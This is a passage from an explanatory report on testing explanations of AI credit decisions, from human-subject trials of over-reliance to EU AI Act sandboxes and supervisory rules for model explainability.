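Leonelli acknowledges that the extraction is the weak point. Suppose a bank letter states that the applicant borrowed 12,000 euros and still owes 5,000, but the language model records a debt of 12,000. The formula then wrongly refuses her, even though its arithmetic is correct. She should see the extracted facts before the lender decides. The facts also have to be specific. If the lender asks the language model to rate her "job stability" from 1 to 5 and feeds the rating into the formula, one of the formula's inputs is still a black box.

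Citing a source for every fact makes such errors easier to find. The system can store the document, page and passage beside each figure, and software can reject any reason without a source. That would have stopped the mortgage models from citing a credit history nobody had given them. But a citation can be genuine and still not support the claim, as with the bank letter, which does contain the figure 12,000. Citations also can't show that the model ignored a document, or prove that a cited fact influenced the decision.

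For an agent, the lender also needs a log of each action, with the exact search, the result, the model version and the instructions in force. It should keep copies of web pages, since they may change. An invented log for the applicant might read:

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the application | Income 30, debt 12, one missed payment |
| 2 | Searches her bank statements for missed payments | Finds one phone bill |
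| 3 | Searches the web for her name | Finds an article about the bankruptcy of someone with the same name |
| 4 | Recommends refusal | Gives "high debt and a missed payment" as the reasons |

The log shows that the agent never looked for savings and that it read an article about somebody else. Neither problem is apparent from the stated reasons. The log doesn't show whether the article affected the recommendation. To find out, the lender can repeat the last step many times with and without the article, keeping the other evidence fixed. Rerunning the whole agent would test that step less well, because the agent might choose different searches.

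However, repeating only the last step can miss an earlier influence. If the agent had stopped searching because the article seemed decisive, removing the article at the end wouldn't supply the bank statements the agent never opened. A reviewer would have to collect the missing evidence and decide the application again.

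## Testing explanations with the people who will use them

The lender can confirm that an explanation is true by rerunning the case, but it has to try the explanation on people to learn whether applicants can understand it or use it to catch a mistake. Researchers seldom do this. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found that only 128 of 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI, or 0.7 percent, included any kind of study with people. The team searched for particular words, so they may have missed some studies, but even several times as many would be a small share.

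### Three levels of testing

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three levels of evaluation. The most realistic is *application-grounded* evaluation, in which real users do their usual task. At the invented lender, loan officers would review actual complaints with and without an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim say researchers should also compare the software's explanations with ones that people write, since an experienced colleague's note might help an officer more.

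In *human-grounded* evaluation, people do a simplified version of the real task. They might see an explanation and predict the model's output for a new applicant, or work out what would have to change for the model to approve her. This costs less because the participants don't need to be experts.

*Functionally-grounded* evaluation uses no human participants. Researchers measure some property of the explanation, such as the number of features it mentions or the depth of a decision tree, and assume that a better score means a more useful explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this mainly when earlier experiments with people have already supported the assumption. Much of the research on explanation methods uses these measures without such experiments.

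### What to measure

Asking people whether they like an explanation, or whether it makes them trust the system more, is the easiest way to test it but not a good one. A friendly tone can increase trust in a bad model, and a lender should want people to trust its model less when the model is wrong. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured trust, reliance and performance separately when ten sonographers used a model to estimate the age of a pregnancy from scans.

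A better test gives people something to do and checks whether they do it correctly. What they should do depends on why they need the explanation:

| Outcome | Who needs it most | Task in the loan case | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model | Developer, regulator | Estimate the score for an income of 30, a debt of 10 and one missed payment | 50, so the lender refuses |
| Spotting the model's errors | Developer, internal reviewer | Look through ten refusals, three of them unsound | Those three and no others |
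| Making better decisions | Loan officer | Review 20 refusals, some of them wrong | Reverse the wrong ones and uphold the rest |
| Finding a ground for appeal | Applicant, court | Compare the refusal letter with the applicant's papers | The debt is 5, not 12 |
| Choosing a workable next step | Applicant | Pick the plan that would lead to approval | Reduce the debt to 5, because a clean payment record alone gives only 56 |

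Experiments have repeatedly found that an explanation that does well on one row may not do well on another, so the lender can't assume that it will.

### Readable models and missed errors

In an early series of experiments, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two features or eight, and people saw either its formula or only its output. For nearly all the apartments, the predictions were the same in every version, so differences in people's answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

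People who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's output most accurately. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box, although following them more closely would have made their own estimates more accurate.

Seeing the formula also made people worse at correcting a serious error. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who could see the formula corrected this prediction less than people who couldn't. A repeat with 750 new participants and lower prices gave the same result.

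Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people were paying too much attention to the formula to notice the unusual apartment, and two further experiments support this. When people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, those who saw the formula corrected its errors better than in the earlier experiments. When the researchers added a note flagging unusual apartments, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

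Loan officers might be more careful than the participants, who were members of the public paid a flat fee and had nothing at stake. Still, the lender could cheaply adopt both remedies by having its officers record a view of the file before seeing the score and having its software flag applicants who differ greatly from past borrowers.

### Explanations that increase agreement

Several early studies found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51 percent of the time, people with an AI's help 75 percent and the AI alone 87 percent. Anything that persuaded people to agree with the AI would have improved their results.

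Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI and people were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge beer or book reviews, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. About 100 people completed each version of each task. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and its level of confidence were right 89 percent of the time, better than either alone. People who also saw an explanation were right 88 percent of the time, which was not a significant difference.

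The average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The second effect is over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's advice when it is mistaken. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could easily see the AI's mistakes in them.

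In a task using beer reviews, 70 percent of people who saw explanations written by experts found the AI's help useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only the AI's confidence. But the first group made no better decisions than the second, so a survey would have been a misleading way to choose between the two versions.

Over-reliance also affects professionals. In a 2023 trial, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. The Hospitalist reports that each clinician assessed nine written cases, and that 226 clinicians received explanations with the AI's predictions while 231 did not. The explanations were heat maps of chest X-rays.

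Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the clinicians were right about 73 percent of the time without AI. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 points with heat maps. The researchers also deliberately built biased models, including one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and heat maps that highlighted irrelevant areas, such as low-density bones, didn't make up for the loss.

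A clinician can tell from a heat map over the bones that something is wrong, but only if she understands what the map represents and knows that bone density has nothing to do with pneumonia. Even then, she has learned only to distrust the model, and she still has to make the diagnosis herself. This is a serious problem for the idea that a human reviewer given an explanation will catch a biased model. Developers have time to investigate something odd in a heat map, but a clinician with a patient in front of her does not.

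### Trials in which explanations helped

The strongest result in favour of explanations comes from a Siemens factory. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) had 48 workers each check 200 pictures of electronic products for defects. Everyone saw the AI's quality score, and half also saw a heat map of where the defect might be. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to faulty and faultless products, was 88.6 percent with the score alone and 96.3 percent with the heat map.

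The workers with heat maps accepted more of the AI's correct predictions and overruled 96.9 percent of its wrong ones, compared with 86.4 percent for the workers without heat maps. They took no longer, about five seconds a picture. Nearly three quarters of them did better than the AI would have alone.

In a second experiment, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 X-rays, and heat maps raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1 to 83.8 percent. With the heat maps, the radiologists accepted more of the AI's correct predictions (82.1 percent instead of 72.4) but overruled fewer of its wrong ones (50.8 percent instead of 57.7). Their accuracy rose because the AI was usually right, and the same tendency to agree with a worse model could have harmed patients.

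Other medical results are mixed. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 percent of the time on their own, 87.7 percent with an AI's prediction and 88.5 percent when they also saw a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight studies, 15.7 percent of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias.

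A trial can also make explanations look more helpful than they are by leaving out difficult cases. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a gain in accuracy, but its researchers tested only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so they couldn't have detected over-reliance. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a better check, in which the researchers secretly replaced the reasons for an insulin dose with shuffled ones in ten cases. If doctors do equally well with real and shuffled reasons, the content of the explanations isn't helping them. The lender could run the same check with its officers, using old files so that no applicant is harmed.

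Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) give the newest summary of the evidence in *AutoAnalysis*. They used AI agents to find, read and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, and the gain was larger when the AI gave an explanation.

That is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations. The comparison is with people working without AI, so the gain includes the benefit of the AI's advice. Studies with explanations may also have differed from the others in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory. They also excluded studies of simple predictive models, so the finding doesn't directly apply to a credit score.

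Among the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by the same researchers, had found a smaller loss of 0.23 across 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. An organisation that adds a human reviewer to improve accuracy should therefore check that accuracy improves. It may still want the reviewer for other reasons, such as giving applicants someone to appeal to.

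### Explaining credit decisions to consumers

Most of these trials tested people who use an AI's advice, but the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) tested people in the position of the applicant. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) showed 8,860 UK adults five decisions about invented credit card applicants. Two decisions were correct and three were wrongful refusals. Participants had to accept or challenge each one, and earned money for correct answers.

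Each participant saw one of four explanations. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, with sources and averages for past applicants, but didn't show how the algorithm used them. The second listed only the features the algorithm used, with their importance and the direction of their effect. The third gave both kinds of information about the features used, and the fourth added the exact rule, such as "if the number of debt collection accounts is below 0.5, accept".

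| Share of participants who | All data | Features used | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged a refusal based on false data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Challenged a refusal that relied too heavily on one feature | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Challenged a refusal that ignored a relevant feature | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Felt confident about challenging wrong decisions | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

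More detail about the algorithm made people slightly better at noticing false data but much worse at noticing a bad rule. In the case people found hardest, the algorithm had ignored an income of £280,000. People who saw the most detail about how the algorithm worked judged the decisions less well than those who saw only the data, yet they were more confident. This is strong evidence against testing a letter by asking customers whether they feel well informed.

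Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see a rule check whether the lender followed it and forget to ask whether it makes sense. They didn't test this directly, but the drop from 71 to 59 percent after they added the rule fits it well. Their suggestion also points to a weakness in the invented lender's adequate letter, because a reader may check the sum and stop there. The letter does mention that the score ignores savings, which might prompt her to think further, but only a test could show whether it does.

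The top row of the table overstates how well people found false data, because some of them challenged the refusal for the wrong reason. In the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), only 69 percent of those who challenged it after seeing all the data identified false data as the problem, compared with 80 percent of those who challenged it after seeing the features used. Multiplying these figures by the shares in the table shows that about 63 percent of everyone shown all the data, and 75 percent of everyone shown the features used, found the actual error. A real applicant needs to find it, because "I disagree" gives a reviewer much less to work with than "my debt is wrong".

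The experiment can't settle what every lender should write. All four groups received some explanation, so the results don't show what would happen without one. The participants judged invented people, knew that the algorithm could make errors, and saw wrong decisions in three cases out of five, probably far more often than real applicants do. The researchers also used a simplified algorithm to decide which refusals were wrong. But the experiment had many participants, the researchers assigned the explanations at random, and the task resembled a real refusal letter more closely than most experiments do.

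### What separates success from failure

These trials differ most clearly in whether the explanation let people check the answer for themselves. An explanation that is hard to check mostly just persuades people to accept the answer. A Siemens worker could look where the heat map pointed and see that a component was missing, but a person answering a law school question had to follow an argument that could be as difficult as the question. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, 17 percent of people reported using explanations to check the AI's judgement of reviews, and only 2 percent did so for the law school questions.

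It also matters whether the person can contribute something the model lacks. The applicant can check her recorded debt, but she probably doesn't know how well debt predicts repayment, and she won't learn that from a list of weights. In the FCA results, people likewise found a false entry more easily than a flaw in the rule.

The explanation also has to give people information they don't already have. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments on text. Explanations reliably helped people recognise deceptive writing but hardly helped them judge whether a text was positive or negative, because the explanations added little to what readers could already see. The paper recommends first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what they missed. The lender could start by giving a few dozen people its plain letter and noting which mistakes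 they make.

The effect of expertise is harder to assess, because it can help or hurt. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites research in which explanations supported less experienced staff and helped with ambiguous cases, but took effort to use and could encourage over-reliance. Novices have more to learn from an explanation but are less able than experts to tell when it is wrong. Experts may gain little from one, as happened with the neurosurgeons. Biased models misled clinicians, so medical training alone isn't enough. People also need to understand what an explanation can and can't show.

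There is less evidence about time pressure. Doshi-Velez and Kim hypothesized in 2017 that people with little time would need different explanations. The Siemens workers decided within seconds because they could check a highlighted spot at a glance, but that doesn't show that a nurse could use a page of reasons as quickly. A hospital should test its triage explanations at the pace of a busy shift, because a nurse who has ten quiet minutes may catch errors that she would miss when rushed.

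### A trial of the loan letters

The invented lender now wants to know whether its new refusal letter helps people find a wrong figure. The lender uses the black-box model, so the letter can't set out the whole calculation. The letter gives the applicant's score of 34, the threshold of 60 and her three recorded figures. It also includes the statements that passed the faithfulness checks, including that she would have been approved with a debt of 5,000 euros but not with a clean payment record alone.

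The control group should get a plain letter with the same score, threshold and figures but none of the added statements. Comparing the new letter with the vague one about "a range of factors" would be too easy a test, because the vague letter has no figures in which people could find an error. Comparing it with the plain letter shows whether the added statements help people or just give them more to read.

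Each participant receives two letters about different invented applicants, together with each applicant's payslip, bank letter and payment history. One letter is accurate and the other contains a false figure, and their order is random. The lender doesn't tell participants how many errors there are, and it varies which figure is false. If the error were always a debt of 12 that should have been 5, the sentence about a debt of 5 would practically give away the answer.

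After reading each letter, the participant says whether anything is wrong and, if so, what the correct figure is. An answer counts as finding the error only if it identifies the incorrect item and gives the correct figure, so "I would appeal" doesn't count. The people who mark the answers shouldn't know which letter the participant received.

Suppose that 60 percent find the error with the plain letter, close to the 63 percent in the FCA's group that saw all the data, and that the lender wants to detect a rise to 70 percent. The usual formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

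n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3)]² / 0.1² ≈ 356

The 0.65 is the average of the two rates, and the 0.1 is the difference between them. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent if the letters are equally good, and the 0.84 gives the lender an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The lender therefore needs 712 people. If each person read only one letter, the lender would need twice as many, because only people whose letter contained a false figure could find one. Detecting a rise of 5 points instead of 10 would take about 1,470 people per group. The FCA planned for 2,215 because it wanted to detect 5 points and compared several explanations at once.

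The lender should recruit people like its applicants, including some whom lenders have recently refused, some who find numbers difficult and some who will read the letter in a second language. An online panel alone will probably include too few of them, so the lender could also recruit through debt advice services. Testing the letter on its own staff or finance students would make it look clearer than it is. The lender should also include enough young borrowers, because people aged 18 to 24 judged the fewest decisions correctly in the FCA's experiment. Participants should read the letters on their own phones or on paper, as real applicants would.

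Before the trial starts, the lender has to write down which results would stop it from sending the letter. The limits below are suggestions and the results are invented:

| Measure | Plain letter | New letter | Stop release if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the false figure | 60% | 70% | The rise is not statistically significant |
| Reported an error in the accurate letter | 8% | 11% | The rate rises by more than 5 points |
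| Chose a plan that would lead to approval | 35% | 74% | Fewer than 70 percent do so |
| Thought a clean payment record would have been enough | 31% | 27% | More than 10 percent think so |

The new letter passes the main test. With 356 people in each group, the real improvement is likely between about 3 and 17 points. False reports rose by only 3 points, so the improvement didn't come from people suspecting everything. Most of them could also pick a workable plan.

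The lender should still not send the letter. More than a quarter of its readers believe that the missed payment alone caused the refusal, although the letter says otherwise. Some would spend years waiting for that payment to drop off their records and then be refused again. The plain letter isn't an acceptable substitute, because it doesn't explain the logic of the decision as EU law requires. The lender has to rewrite the sentence about the missed payment, perhaps moving it next to the figure, and test the new version on people who haven't seen the old one.

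Even with a letter that passed every test, 30 percent of readers would miss a false figure about themselves. The lender can't treat their silence as proof that its data are right, so it also has to check samples of its records against the original documents.

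## Testing under a regulator's supervision

If the lender runs all of these tests itself, it also decides which results to act on and which to disclose. In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator supervises and advises on the testing of a new system for a limited time, so the regulator can see the system's explanations before it is widely used. Otherwise, regulators mostly see explanations during inspections or after complaints.

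### From application to exit report

Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, has run a sandbox for AI since 2021. *From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation* (Paul and Åm, 2025) is based on its documents and interviews with three of its officials. An organisation applies with a project and the legal questions it wants to settle. Datatilsynet chose four of 25 applicants in the first round and four of 21 in the second, favouring questions whose answers would also help others.

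The first meeting narrows the questions to a manageable number. A team, normally a project manager and two specialists such as a lawyer and a technologist, then works with the participant for three to six months. At the end, Datatilsynet publishes an exit report.

Participants get advice but no exemption from the law, although some financial technology sandboxes offer exemptions. Participants can ignore the advice, but they remain responsible for complying, and Datatilsynet can still take action against them later. For the invented lender, the main benefit would be an early answer to a question such as whether its letter may leave out the points for each feature.

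### Sandboxes under the AI Act

Every EU member state must have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than the AI Act originally required. The amended text, in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, lets countries share one. The European Commission's AI Office may also open an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises, such as those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Article 58 leaves the detailed rules to an implementing act, which the Commission has drafted.

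The provider and the authority agree on a plan for developing and testing the system before it goes on the market or into use. The lender is already using its black box to refuse people, so it is too late to test that version under such a plan. The software company could submit the next version for testing, with the lender as its partner.

During the project, the authority helps to identify risks and can suspend testing if a serious risk can't be reduced. Afterwards it writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons, and on request it certifies what the provider successfully completed. Other authorities must take these documents "positively into account" when they assess the system, which can speed up the assessment but doesn't replace it.

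A provider that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined for breaching the AI Act. The protection extends to other laws only if the authorities responsible for them actively supervised the project and gave guidance on compliance. If the data protection authority took no part, it could still fine the provider under the GDPR. The provider also remains liable for damage to other people, so an applicant who was wrongly refused during the test and then borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate could still sue.

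Paul and Åm cite critics who argue that testing high-risk systems on real people without the threat of fines amounts to an exemption in practice. The objection is strongest if the testing plan is lax. A plan that required an officer to check every refusal during the test would protect applicants much better.

Article 59 lets participants develop certain systems in the public interest, for example in health care or public services, using personal data collected for another purpose. The lender's model would probably not qualify. According to WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024), this processing must not lead to decisions that affect the people the data is about.

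### Testing on real people outside a sandbox

A provider can also test a high-risk system in real conditions without joining a sandbox. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.60* lists the first steps as submitting a testing plan, obtaining the authority's approval and registering the test. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the provider may treat the plan as approved, unless national law requires an explicit decision. A test can last six months and be extended once, by up to another six.

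The preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls for participants' informed consent. Article 61 lists what they must be told first, including the purpose of the test, how long it will last and how to ask the provider to reverse or disregard the system's output. An applicant in such a test who scored 34 could therefore ask the lender to decide without the score.

The 2026 amendments extended these tests beyond the uses in Annex III to AI in products such as medical devices, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* shows. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 60a AI Act Testing of high-risk AI systems* lets member states allow similar tests for another group of products, including cars and aircraft. These changes have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

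### Norway's sick-leave prediction

NAV, Norway's welfare agency, joined the Norwegian sandbox with an almost ready tool that predicted how long a person's sick leave would last. By week 26 of an absence, NAV must hold a meeting with the person, the employer and whoever certified the sick leave, unless a meeting is obviously unnecessary. It must decide by week 17 whether to hold one. NAV hoped the predictions would spare people unnecessary meetings.

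According to the exit report on NAV (2022), its advisers would see the prediction with three factors that pointed to a longer absence and three that pointed to a shorter one, next to the employer's and the person's views on whether they needed a meeting. A busy adviser couldn't use a list of 100 variables, so NAV planned to group them and show a selection. Advisers would also get a general description of the model and instructions for using its predictions.

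NAV wanted to tell people on sick leave in advance which variables the model used and that they could object to the prediction. It was also considering telling each person the main factors in their own case. An adviser would make the decision, so the GDPR didn't clearly require an explanation of the model's logic. Datatilsynet still saw good reasons to give one, partly because NAV has so much more power than the people it deals with.

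A list of three factors that lengthen the prediction and three that shorten it is easy to read, but it can wrongly suggest that the two groups matter equally. If the first three add 60 days and the other three subtract five, the adviser needs to see those numbers.

Datatilsynet and NAV discussed the risk that advisers might follow every prediction, which would make the decision automatic in practice, and the opposite risk that they might ignore the tool. The exit report recommends training, understandable explanations and routine checks on whether decisions have become automatic. But it describes no trial of the display with advisers, and in experiments elsewhere, explanations have sometimes made people more likely to accept wrong advice.

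Even an accurate explanation of the prediction might not have justified a meeting. The exit report mentions pregnant women, some of whom may be absent for a long time but plainly do not need a meeting. Giving three true reasons to expect such a woman's long absence would explain the prediction without showing that she needed to attend.

The project stalled on a different problem. Datatilsynet concluded that NAV could lawfully use AI to support these decisions, but doubted that existing law allowed NAV to build the model from the records of people previously on sick leave. NAV could use the model only if it had been developed lawfully. Datatilsynet's *NAV*, an English summary, therefore calls for clear legislation if NAV is to develop the model further. As far as Paul and Åm could tell in 2025, nobody had followed this up, which surprised the officials they interviewed. The sandbox improved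 the legal analysis but produced no evidence that the explanations worked.

### A police tool chosen for its readability

In another Norwegian project, the Police University College planned a tool called PrevBOT to detect adults grooming children in online chats. Datatilsynet describes a plan to build it on a Tsetlin machine, which learns combinations of simple conditions. Each combination votes for or against a category. One might be "asks the child's age and asks her to keep the chat secret". An investigator could read the combinations that had voted for "grooming", so the method seemed likely to provide better explanations than a neural network.

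PrevBOT was at an early stage, so this expectation had not been tested. According to Paul and Åm, Datatilsynet found no sufficient legal basis for analysing live chats to train the model, or for using past criminal cases in its risk assessments. Officials said their 10 to 12 pages on using court cases were closer to "do it this way" than to a yes or no. The project did find it ethical to begin research on criminal case data.

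In both projects, the quality of the explanations could matter only after the right to use the training data was settled. The lender should likewise check that it is allowed to train a model on past borrowers' records before paying for a trial of its letters.

### How financial supervisors examine explanations

Most banks and insurers will never enter a sandbox, but their supervisors can examine their models at any time. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the rules and found that few national authorities had specific guidelines on managing model risk, and that many of those guidelines did not mention explainability. The paper was written for the Financial Stability Institute, which supports financial supervisors worldwide.

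The guidelines indirectly require models to be explainable. Senior managers must understand a model well enough to challenge it, developers must document its logic and limits, and independent reviewers must judge whether it is sound. The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, looks more closely when a firm has to justify decisions to clients or others. It examines what drives the results and how the model behaves under different conditions.

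Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors may need to require more than one explanation method for a complex model. Since these methods can share a weakness, a supervisor should also watch the lender rerun some real loan applications with one fact changed.

Supervisors differ most over models that a firm buys. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a model unfit for use if the firm doesn't fully understand it. The US guidelines in the review let a bank rely more on varying the inputs and comparing the model with others, and Japan's accept a review based on the best information available. The Emirati rule would stop the invented lender from using its black box. The American approach could allow it, because trial applications have already revealed the jump in the score at a debt of 10. In a UK survey cited in the paper, half of the firms said they only partly understood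 the AI they used because other companies had supplied it.

*Guideline E-23*, from Canada's supervisor of banks and insurers, OSFI, covers explainability at each stage of a model's life and takes effect on 1 May 2027. Before building a model, a firm must consider how much explanation it needs. The firm must then set explainability requirements during development and have independent reviewers check whether the model is explainable enough for its intended use. When the model goes into service, the right people must receive the explanations. OSFI added much of this after firms asked for more guidance.

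The guideline mainly protects institutions from financial loss, including loss from reputational damage, and benefits applicants only indirectly. A bank could satisfy its reviewers with a thorough technical file and still send an applicant a useless letter, so the supervisor should ask to see the letter as well.

### Accepting a less explainable model

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let a firm use a model that falls only somewhat short of the normal standard of explanation if it performs "unambiguously and significantly" better than simpler ones. The firm would need extra safeguards, such as frequent stability tests, closer monitoring and stronger human oversight, and would have to be ready to switch the model off quickly.

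The performance condition may be hard to meet in lending, where a readable model predicted almost as well as boosted trees on the credit data described earlier. If the lender's black box did predict much better, the lender could still limit which decisions the black box makes. It could send an application to an officer whenever the old formula and the black box disagree. For example, an applicant with an income of 50, a debt of 12 and one missed payment gets 66 points from the old formula, which would approve her, but 54 from the black box, which would refuse her. The lender could also add a circuit breaker, an automatic stop that hands all applications to officers if, say, the daily refusal rate jumps from its usual 30 percent to 45.

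Monitoring can protect applicants as a group, but these safeguards wouldn't help the original applicant much, because both models refuse her. She would still need an explanation of her refusal that is true of the black box.

For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest limiting how far an opaque model can lower the requirement. Suppose the standard method requires 100 million euros, the bank's opaque model calculates 60 million, and the supervisor sets a floor of 80 percent of the standard requirement. The bank must then hold 80 million. It still gains something from a better model, but the floor limits the damage a hidden error can do.

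OSFI doesn't prohibit any type of model. Its guideline lets a firm approve a model with known weaknesses if the firm has safeguards to compensate, or if the people involved with the model justify its use. The second option is too lenient for decisions about individuals. A firm could offer higher profits as its justification, so a supervisor should expect safeguards as well.

### What a harmonised standard would prove

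A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists it, authorities presume that a system following it meets the legal requirements it covers. Delays to the standards for high-risk AI helped cause the 2026 postponement. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the Commission must now request standards covering both the AI Act and the laws on particular products, so that manufacturers need to follow only one set.

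The software company could use a transparency standard to support its claim that its instructions let the lender interpret the scores, but an authority could still show that they don't. The presumption wouldn't extend to the lender's letter, because these standards cover the requirements for high-risk systems, while the applicant's rights come from Article 86, the GDPR and consumer credit law.

Following the ISO/IEC specification on explainability may show that the lender took care, but it creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act because the specification is not a harmonised standard.

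### How far the results can be trusted

Sandboxes admit few projects, and those aren't typical. By the end of 2024, Norway had completed 16, of which 13 at least partly involved the public sector. Large public bodies had the staff and experience to take part, so the results may be a poor guide for a small private lender.

The tests can be small too. When the Norwegian University of Science and Technology tested Microsoft's Copilot assistant in the sandbox, it gave 15 selected users full access. That was enough to expose serious privacy problems, and the university decided against full deployment. But a problem that affects one user in ten has about a one in five chance of affecting none of 15 randomly chosen users (0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21). Real-world tests also require participants' consent, and people who don't take part because they distrust lenders or struggle with the consent form may be the most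 likely to misread the explanation.

Norway publishes its exit reports, but under the AI Act the public may see one only if the provider and the authority both agree. Authorities must publish annual reports or extracts from them, but these need not include the wording of an explanation or the share of readers who misunderstood it. A company whose explanation failed has little reason to agree to publication, so other companies may repeat its mistake.

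Taking part in a sandbox can also look like approval, although Datatilsynet states that its conclusions are neither binding decisions nor prior approval. Simplifai, which took an archiving assistant through the Norwegian sandbox, quotes a Datatilsynet lawyer on its website who found "nothing fundamentally problematic" about using AI for public archives. It also quotes her reservations, including that a fully automated version would probably face a legal challenge, but a buyer who reads quickly may remember only the first remark. If the lender mentions a sandbox to its customers, it should name the version tested and state that the regulator did not approve it.

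Even a sound result goes out of date. If the software company raises the penalty for a missed payment, for example, the tested sentence "with a debt of 5,000 euros you would have been approved" becomes bad advice.

The way people read explanations also changes. The exit report on NAV warns that explanations can, over time, seem standardised and give advisers little guidance. An adviser who reads the first 20 carefully may skim the next 2,000, so a trial in her first week is weak evidence of how she will read them in her second year.

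### The evidence file

The lender needs a file that lets a regulator check its claims without relying on its summary. OSFI's list of records is a good start. It includes the model's version, owner, reviewer, approver, data sources, approved uses, limitations and next review date. The lender should add evidence about the explanations themselves:

| Item | For the invented lender | What the regulator can check |
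|---|---|---|
| Purpose and limits | Consumer loans only, with the largest permitted amount | Whether the lender uses the model for anything else |
| Simpler alternatives | Results for the old formula, an additive model and the black box on the same borrowers | What the lender gains from the less readable model |
| Explanations in use | Every version of the letter, with its dates and the legal duties it serves | What applicants were told |
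| Checks against the model | "Debt of 5" confirmed at 60 points; "16 points" for the missed payment withheld because the real change was 22 | Whether the statements are true |
| User trials | The method and all results, including the letter that 27 percent misread | Whether people understand the letter |
| Decision records | An index of all decisions, and the results of rerunning old ones | Whether the records are complete |
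| Reviews and appeals | How many refusals officers reviewed and reversed, with their reasons | Whether human review is real |
| Known gaps | Savings ignored; groups missing from the trial | Where to look harder |

The failed letter belongs in the file because it shows that the trial could detect a bad explanation. An index of all decisions lets the regulator pick its own sample of cases. The lender should also keep confidential material, such as the model's weights, in a separate part of the file so that it can show the rest to a court or an appeal body.

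The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to have a plan for monitoring them after release. The European Parliament and Council of the EU have given the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan. The lender can start monitoring now, because most of the evidence comes from its own letters and officers.

### When to test again

OSFI requires a new review when a firm develops or modifies a model, when its performance breaches a limit, when its data change significantly and at scheduled intervals. None of these triggers concerns a change in the people who read the explanations, so the lender needs some more:

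| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version or threshold, including a supplier's update | Every check against the model, especially of targets such as "a debt of 5" |
| New data source or definition | Checks of the recorded facts, and the explanations that use them |
| Accuracy or refusal rates outside the set limits | The review of the model, then the checks on its explanations |
| New wording, layout or language | The user trial |
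| New kind of applicant, such as students | The user trial with those applicants, and checks on their cases |
| Officers uphold nearly every refusal | A test with old files that contain planted errors |
| Several complaints with the same misunderstanding | A trial of that sentence with new readers |
| New law or court ruling | The legal review of the letter |

A change to the model can also bring new legal duties, because the AI Act's transitional rule for existing systems stops applying once the design changes significantly. The lender should therefore ask the software company about the legal effect of an update before installing it.

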